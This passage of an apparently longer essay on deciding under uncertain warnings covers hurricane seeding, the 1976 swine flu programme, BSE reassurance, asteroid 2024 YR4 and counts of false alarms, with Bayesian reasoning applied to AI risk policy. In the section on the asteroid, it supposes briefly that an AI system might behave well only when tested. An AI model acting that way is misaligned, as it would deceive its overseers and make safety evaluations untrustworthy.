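People in these experiments noticed that a number was uncertain but paid little attention to how uncertain it was. In one of their online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range and found no significant change in how uncertain people thought the number was. This is a problem for the assumption that listeners revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, and it matters because the best policy can be clear when the range is narrow but not when it is wide. But the participants had no context for judging whether a range was wide, and an official adviser could provide some.

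Trust may also matter less than the models of deference imply. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions* reports experiments with 3,761 people that raised trust in science without significantly changing intentions to keep a distance from others, wash hands, wear a mask or get vaccinated. But the experiments raised trust in science generally, and people may already have settled their views on these measures, so the result is weaker evidence about a new warning from a particular expert.

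### What false alarms do

Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which people earned virtual money by responding to forecasts of freezing weather. False alarms reduced their trust in the warnings and led to worse decisions. The researchers called false alarms a "subtle" reason people ignore warnings. Stating the probability of freezing increased compliance and improved decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

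Bayes's rule gives a reason why stating a probability should help. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a forecaster's probabilities are right and that the disasters she describes never happen. If she gives a disaster a 90 percent chance and it doesn't happen, the chance that her probabilities are right falls from 50 to 9 percent. If she had said 5 percent, it would fall only to 49 percent. After ten such 5 percent warnings about unrelated disasters that never came, it would still be 37 percent. Caviola and colleagues found that people make some allowance of this kind, blaming a warner less for a danger that never appeared if she had said how likely it was.

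People are worse at judging how much false alarms matter. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, studied how much people would pay for warning signals that made different kinds of error. Participants did not lower their offers enough for false alarms when the danger was unlikely, or for missed dangers when it was likely. They seemed to treat the two errors as interchangeable, and neither their attitudes to risk nor their skill with Bayes's rule fully explained this.

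False alarms and misses can reduce a test's value by very different amounts. In the running example, the safety test is worth 4.66 when it gives false alarms 10 percent of the time and misses 10 percent of catastrophes. Doubling the false alarm rate lowers its value to 2.33, while doubling the miss rate lowers it only to 3.25, because catastrophes are rare and there are few to miss. A government that treated the two errors alike would pay the same for either of these worse tests.

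Warnings can fail even when they are accurate and new. *Warning* (2026) argues that a warning draws attention to the behaviour it is meant to prevent, such as texting while driving. The behaviour is usually rewarding, and people who learn from experience give too little weight to rare outcomes, so some may be more inclined to try it after the warning. The same could happen with a risky use of AI that nearly always goes well. If each organisation that adopted it had a 5 percent chance of disaster each year, about 60 percent would see none in ten years, and the warning would seem wrong to them.

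## Government decisions made before the severity was known

Participants in the experiments gave and received warnings about imaginary dangers, but governments have had to act on real ones. A few of those decisions left detailed records of what experts said, what options officials considered and what happened next.

### Seeding hurricanes

In the 1960s the US government tested whether aircraft could weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into their clouds to freeze the very cold water there. The meteorologist Chris Landsea explains that the scientists hoped to compete with a hurricane's natural circulation by forming a new ring of clouds just outside the eyewall, the ring of violent storms around the centre. They seeded four hurricanes between 1961 and 1971, all far from land. After they seeded Hurricane Debbie on two days in August 1969, its peak winds fell by 31 percent the first time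 and 15 percent the second.

Officials then had to decide whether to seed a hurricane that was about to hit the coast. Ronald Howard, James Matheson and Warner North analysed the choice in *The Decision to Seed Hurricanes* (1972), which Howard (1983) later reprinted in a collection on decision analysis. They considered three hypotheses about the average effect of seeding:

| Average effect on peak winds | Probability before Debbie | Probability after Debbie |
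|---|---|---|
| Lowers them by 15 percent | 15% | 49% |
| None | 75% | 49% |
| Raises them by 10 percent | 10% | 2% |

Winds also rise and fall naturally in the last 12 hours before landfall, so a seeded hurricane may strengthen even if seeding helps. Howard, Matheson and North therefore worked out the chances of five outcomes with and without seeding. They assumed that a hurricane would cause $100 million of property damage if its winds did not change, and that damage rises steeply with wind speed.

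| Change in peak winds | Chance if seeded | Chance if not seeded | Property damage, $ million | Responsibility cost, as a share of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +32% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 335.8 | 50% |
| +16% | 14.3% | 20.6% | 191.1 | 30% |
| 0 | 39.2% | 48.0% | 100.0 | 5% |
| −16% | 25.5% | 20.6% | 46.7 | 0 |
| −34% | 17.2% | 5.4% | 16.3 | 0 |

Seeding reduces the expected loss by about 19 percent, from $116.0 million to $94.3 million, which includes $250,000 for the seeding itself.

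The last column, the responsibility cost, applies only to seeded hurricanes. It is the additional loss, such as lawsuits and public anger, when damage comes from a storm the government has altered. A seeded hurricane has an 18 percent chance of strengthening substantially, compared with 26 percent for an unseeded one, but people would blame the government for the seeded one. Averaged over the outcomes, the responsibility cost adds $16.5 million to the expected loss from seeding, for a total of $110.9 million. Seeding is still better by about $5 million, but it would be worse than not seeding if the responsibility cost were a third higher.

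The responsibility cost also makes research more valuable. If scientists could find out which of the three hypotheses is true, the government would seed only if seeding helps. Its expected loss would fall to $97.3 million, so the knowledge is worth $13.6 million for a single hurricane. Without the responsibility cost, the knowledge would be worth only about $1.2 million, because seeding a hurricane to no effect would waste $250,000. One more experimental seeding would be worth about $3 million, roughly twelve times the assumed cost of seeding, even if the government used the result for only one hurricane.

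The calculation depends heavily on Hurricane Debbie. The rise from 15 to 49 percent in the probability that seeding helps is about what Bayes's rule gives if the two reductions are independent evidence, but both came from the same storm. If we count only the larger reduction, the probability rises only to 44 percent, and the advantage of seeding falls from about $5 million to less than $1 million.

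People can also dispute whether the responsibility cost belongs in the calculation. A family that loses its house suffers the same loss whether or not the storm was seeded, and compensation mostly moves money from taxpayers to victims. But an angry public might stop useful seeding in future, which would be a loss to society. An official who also counts the damage to her own career resembles the biased experts in the models of advice. Klima (2011) notes that a natural hurricane is legally a random event, but modifying one raises questions of liability. The statistician Frederick Mosteller, in *Field Experimentation in Weather Modification*, thought the analysis and the published letters about it fell far short of a full study of costs and benefits. Such a study would have to include losses in one region that offset gains in another, and disputes between countries.

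The government never seeded a hurricane that threatened the coast. The experiments ended in 1983 without significant results, according to Klima, and meteorologists found that unseeded hurricanes often go through changes like Debbie's. Seeding probably does nothing, a hypothesis that had a 49 percent probability in the analysis. The outcome shows how much two encouraging results can move an estimate when natural variation is large, though it does not make the analysis wrong.

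### Vaccinating a country against swine flu

In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the 1918 strain, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. According to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), experts took it so seriously because, as far as they knew, a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, and two theories about the timing of flu epidemics suggested that one was due.

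David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended that the government buy 200 million doses of vaccine and let the states plan how to give them. The White House budget office asked how likely the virus was to return, how serious an epidemic would be, and whether scientists agreed with Sencer. The answers to the first two questions are the main inputs to an expected-loss calculation. In March President Ford met leading flu and public health experts, who voted unanimously for mass vaccination, though many felt he had already decided. Congress provided $135 million.

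A rough calculation suggests that buying the vaccine was reasonable. The 1957 flu pandemic cost the United States $7 billion and the 1968 pandemic cost $3.9 billion, counting deaths, medical care and lost work. If vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, spending $135 million was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic like the one in 1957 was above about 4 percent, or if the chance of one like that in 1968 was above about 7 percent. A much smaller chance of a pandemic like the one in 1918 would have been enough.

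The government could buy vaccine without committing to inject it. One member of the CDC's advisory committee suggested storing the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The committee hardly discussed the idea in its formal session. By some accounts, Sencer and a few others rejected it during a break, because many people could fall ill before the vaccine reached them. Something similar had happened in 1957, when massive outbreaks began after doctors had used only about a quarter of the doses.

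The strength of this objection depends on the chance of a pandemic and the harm vaccination might do. After the programme began, doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal nerve disease. It affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, and six of the first 107 reported patients died. At those rates, vaccinating all 200 million Americans would have killed roughly 55 to 110 people. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans. If storing the vaccine would have raised a similar death toll by a tenth, immediate vaccination would have saved lives on average if the chance of a pandemic was above about 2 to 3 percent. The officials could not have made this calculation in March, because nobody had yet linked the vaccine to the disease, but it suggests that their preference for speed would have been defensible even if they had known of the link.

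The swine flu vaccination program was less defensible by the autumn of 1976, when vaccination began. No further outbreak had followed the one at Fort Dix. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and had concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. Suppose that the chance of a pandemic was 10 percent in March, and that a coming pandemic had a 20 percent chance of going undetected until October. The absence of further outbreaks alone would then have lowered the probability of a pandemic to about 2 percent. At that probability, storing the vaccine was at least nearly as good as administering it. The option value of waiting had grown because the vaccine now existed and the evidence had become more reassuring.

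Sencer said that officials reconsidered the programme several times. But when the next health secretary asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to investigate, the first of their closing comments, in the chapter *Reflections*, was about the need for a basis for programme review. If officials had agreed in March what evidence would justify injections in October, they could have stored the vaccine without appearing to retreat.

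The government suspended vaccination in December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter. The federal government and the states had spent over $120 million, and more than 4,100 lawsuits cost the federal government roughly another $100 million. Neustadt and Fineberg write in *The Swine Flu Affair* that health authorities also gradually lost credibility.

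None of this proves that the decision was bad. If the chance of a pandemic is 10 percent, a government can be right to prepare even though the preparations will prove unnecessary nine times out of ten. A fair judgment depends on what the officials knew, what they could easily have learned, and whether they compared the available policies. By that standard, buying the vaccine was sound, but starting to inject people without comparing the policies again was not. Hansen and Tickner are more lenient and think that mass vaccination was not obviously wrong, even with hindsight.

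### Reassurance about BSE

Mad cow disease, or BSE, is a fatal brain disease that vets identified in British cattle in 1986. The official inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, described it in the opening of its report as "a known hazard to cattle and an unknown hazard to humans" (quoted in Farrar and Davis, 2000, *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*). The government's scientific advisers thought the danger to people was remote. Ministers acted on this advice by ordering precautions, including the removal from human food of the parts of cattle most likely to carry the disease, and by telling the public that beef was safe.

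In 1990 a cat developed a disease similar to BSE, which suggested that BSE might pass between species more easily than the related disease in sheep. The chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, responded by saying that beef was safe. According to the inquiry's report, as quoted by The Telegraph, he believed this only because the potentially infective parts of the animal were being removed, but he did not say so. Davies's model of experts who give simple advice describes this kind of omission. The omission mattered because the inquiry also found serious failures in enforcing the safety measures. If the public had known that safety depended on removing those parts, people might have asked whether slaughterhouses were doing it.

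In a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 2001), one member said that ministers had known since February 1988, well before the cat fell ill, that civil servants were worried about a link with human health. The member also said that the government had not trusted the public to understand the uncertainty.

On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people. By October 2000 variant CJD, the human form of the disease, had killed 77 people, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*. The British total eventually reached 178.

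The inquiry found that ministers had believed the risk to be remote and had been preoccupied with preventing an overreaction, according to the summary that the agriculture minister read out (Brown, 2000, *Statement by the Rt Hon Nick Brown at the BSE Inquiry Report*). The inquiry did not accuse the government of lying, but it called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and said that in 1996 people felt betrayed and lost confidence in official statements about risk. Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary who made the 1996 announcement, told the BBC that he had been wrong to say that there was "no conceivable risk" from beef (BBC News, 2000, *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE*).

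Bayes's rule helps explain why a remote risk and no risk are such different things to announce. Suppose people think an official is equally likely to be well informed or to know nothing, and that a danger nobody understands has a 20 percent chance of being real. If the danger then proves real, their confidence that she was well informed falls from 50 percent to

- 20 percent if she had put the chance at 5 percent;
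- 0.5 percent if she had put it at one in a thousand;
- zero if she had ruled it out.

A false reassurance therefore damages trust far more when it is absolute. The experiments on uncertainty suggest that officials would have lost little by giving a range, although they did not involve a food that millions of people ate every day. Nobody knows how far beef sales would have fallen if ministers had been frank in 1990. According to the Health Foundation's summary, the inquiry advised taking reasonable precautions even when a risk to people seems unlikely, and being open about the risk.

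### An asteroid whose danger rose and then vanished

On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid that had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. In late January the chance passed 1 percent, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network notifies governments. According to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Phew! 'City killer' asteroid won't hit our Moon after all*, it rose from 1.2 percent to 2.3, 2.6 and, on 18 February 2025, 3.1 percent. Within days, new observations brought it close to zero.

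Three increases in a row in the estimated chance of impact are normal for an asteroid that will narrowly miss the Earth, though to many people they probably looked like a trend. Astronomers calculate a range of possible paths, and the chance of impact is the share of those paths that hit the Earth. New observations narrow the range. While the Earth is still inside the range, it takes up a larger share of it, so the chance rises. Once the range no longer includes the Earth, the chance falls to near zero.

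If the possible positions follow a normal curve with standard deviation *σ*, and the best estimate misses the Earth by a distance *m*, the chance of impact is proportional to

(1/*σ*) × e^(−*m*²/(2*σ*²))

This is largest when *σ* equals *m*. If the best estimate stays the same and the peak is 3.1 percent, the chance changes as follows.

| Standard deviation of the possible positions | Chance of impact |
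|---|---|
| 4 × *m* | 1.2% |
| 2 × *m* | 2.3% |
| *m* | 3.1% |
| *m* ÷ 2 | 1.4% |
| *m* ÷ 4 | 0.007% |

The close match with the published figures is partly luck, because the best estimate also moves as observations come in.

If astronomers' probabilities are calibrated, the average of the possible later values equals the current one, so they should not have expected the chance of an impact to rise. Of the asteroids that they rate at 1.2 percent, up to 39 percent could later reach 3.1 percent, since 0.39 × 3.1 is about 1.2. If that many did, all the others would have to fall to zero without getting that high. About 97 of every 100 asteroids that reach 3.1 percent will still miss.

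The chance of a lunar impact also rose, from 1.7 to 4.3 percent, according to The Weather Network's *Asteroid's odds of hitting the Moon have now more than doubled* (2025). It fell to zero after the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again in February 2026, which cut the uncertainty in its position in the sky from 700 to 50 milliarcseconds. According to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), the asteroid will pass 22,900 km from the Moon, give or take 800 km, and will not hit the Earth in the next 100 years.

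Governments had to do little more than pay for telescope time. The possible impact was almost eight years away, so waiting a few weeks for better measurements did no harm. The choice would have been harder if the asteroid had faded from view with the chance of impact still at 3 percent, because it would not have come close again until 2028, leaving only four years to build and launch a mission to deflect it.

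Uncertainty about AI misalignment is harder to resolve than uncertainty about an asteroid, where every observation bears on one quantity, its orbit. Researchers can measure how often an AI system fails a safety test, but converting that rate into a chance of catastrophe requires the kind of theory that, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted, astronomers have and AI forecasters lack. Developers also replace their systems every few months, so a result may be out of date before people agree on what it means. An AI system might also behave well only when it is being tested. For these reasons, an estimate of AI risk could stay at 3 percent for decades. People may suffer harm from AI while they wait to learn more, so governments would have to choose a policy at that probability.

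### How often are precautions unnecessary?

Hansen and Tickner studied swine flu as part of a search for false alarms. The European Environment Agency had published a collection of cases in which governments ignored early warnings, but critics of precaution say that governments more often act on false alarms. The agency's editors asked industry representatives for examples and received none that they considered suitable. For the agency's second collection, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had described as a false alarm or as overregulation.

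They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence supported at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist. Their full list divides as follows.

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risks, such as acid rain | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Alarms that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Harmless in one respect but not in others | 7 |
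| Measures that might have created a different risk | 6 |
| False positives | 4 |

The four false positives were the swine flu programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on using radiation to kill germs in food, and a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with neglected warnings, and that fear of them should not prevent justified precautions.

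The figure of 4 in 88 is too weak to support that conclusion. Most of the cases came from a few books and articles that criticise regulation, and some of the cases, such as global warming, were well-established dangers. Including these makes false positives look rare. Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner judged to be either a real risk or a false positive, 4 were false positives, or about 12 percent. If all the uncertain cases also proved harmless, the figure would be 36 out of 64, or 56 percent.

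The definition also leaves out much of what critics complain about. It does not count a rule that costs far too much to remove a small but real risk, or an alarm that spreads without any regulation. Hansen and Tickner list the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism as an unregulated alarm, although it led many British parents not to vaccinate their children. A commentary published by Cambridge Network objects to this exclusion and calls the judgment of "high confidence" subjective. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify cases differently. They list BSE and its human form as uncertain, although the British inquiry had concluded years earlier that the link between the two was clear.

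If unnecessary precautions really are rare, however, governments may be acting too late. If a precaution costs a tenth of the harm it would prevent, a government should take it whenever the chance of harm is above 10 percent, and precautions taken just above that threshold will prove unnecessary almost nine times out of ten. Hansen and Tickner similarly say that regulators concentrate on avoiding false positives and so miss more real dangers. To judge whether governments act too late, we need to know the cost of each kind of mistake and the probabilities that officials held at the time, as well as the number of mistakes.

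### Missing comparisons and missing cases

To know whether a decision helped, we would have to know what would have happened otherwise. According to Resources, the director of the project that seeded Hurricane Ginger in 1971 said that the hurricane's clouds and structure had changed, but nobody could observe the same hurricane without seeding. Similarly, historians of BSE can count the people who died, but not those whom the precautions saved or whom earlier frankness might have saved. A successful precaution is especially hard to recognise because it leaves the same record as an unnecessary one. The asteroid is an exception, since its orbit shows what would have happened whatever governments had done.

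Case histories also cover an unrepresentative set of warnings. People write about disasters that someone predicted and about expensive measures that proved unnecessary, but seldom about warnings that everyone correctly ignored. Suppose, for illustration, that governments receive 1,000 warnings, 50 of them about real dangers, and act on a tenth of each kind. They would correctly ignore 855 warnings, few of which would appear in case histories.

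| Warnings | Number | Share recorded | Number recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger, ignored | 45 | 90% | 40.5 |
| Real danger, acted on | 5 | 20% | 1 |
| No danger, acted on | 95 | 20% | 19 |
| No danger, ignored | 855 | 1% | 8.6 |

Of the recorded warnings, 60 percent were right, compared with 5 percent of all warnings. Someone who knew only the recorded warnings would trust the next one far too much. Different recording habits could make people trust warnings too little, for instance if newspapers reported every false alarm but ignored the dangers that governments had quietly prevented. The record also leaves out warnings that experts never gave because they feared blame.

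Astronomers avoid most of this bias because they publish a list of every known asteroid that could hit the Earth, with the probability of impact, and remove an asteroid only when they can rule out an impact. A government could keep a similar register of warnings about new technologies, recording each expert's probability and the policy options on the day the warning arrived. The register would take many years to fill, but it would include the warnings that came to nothing.
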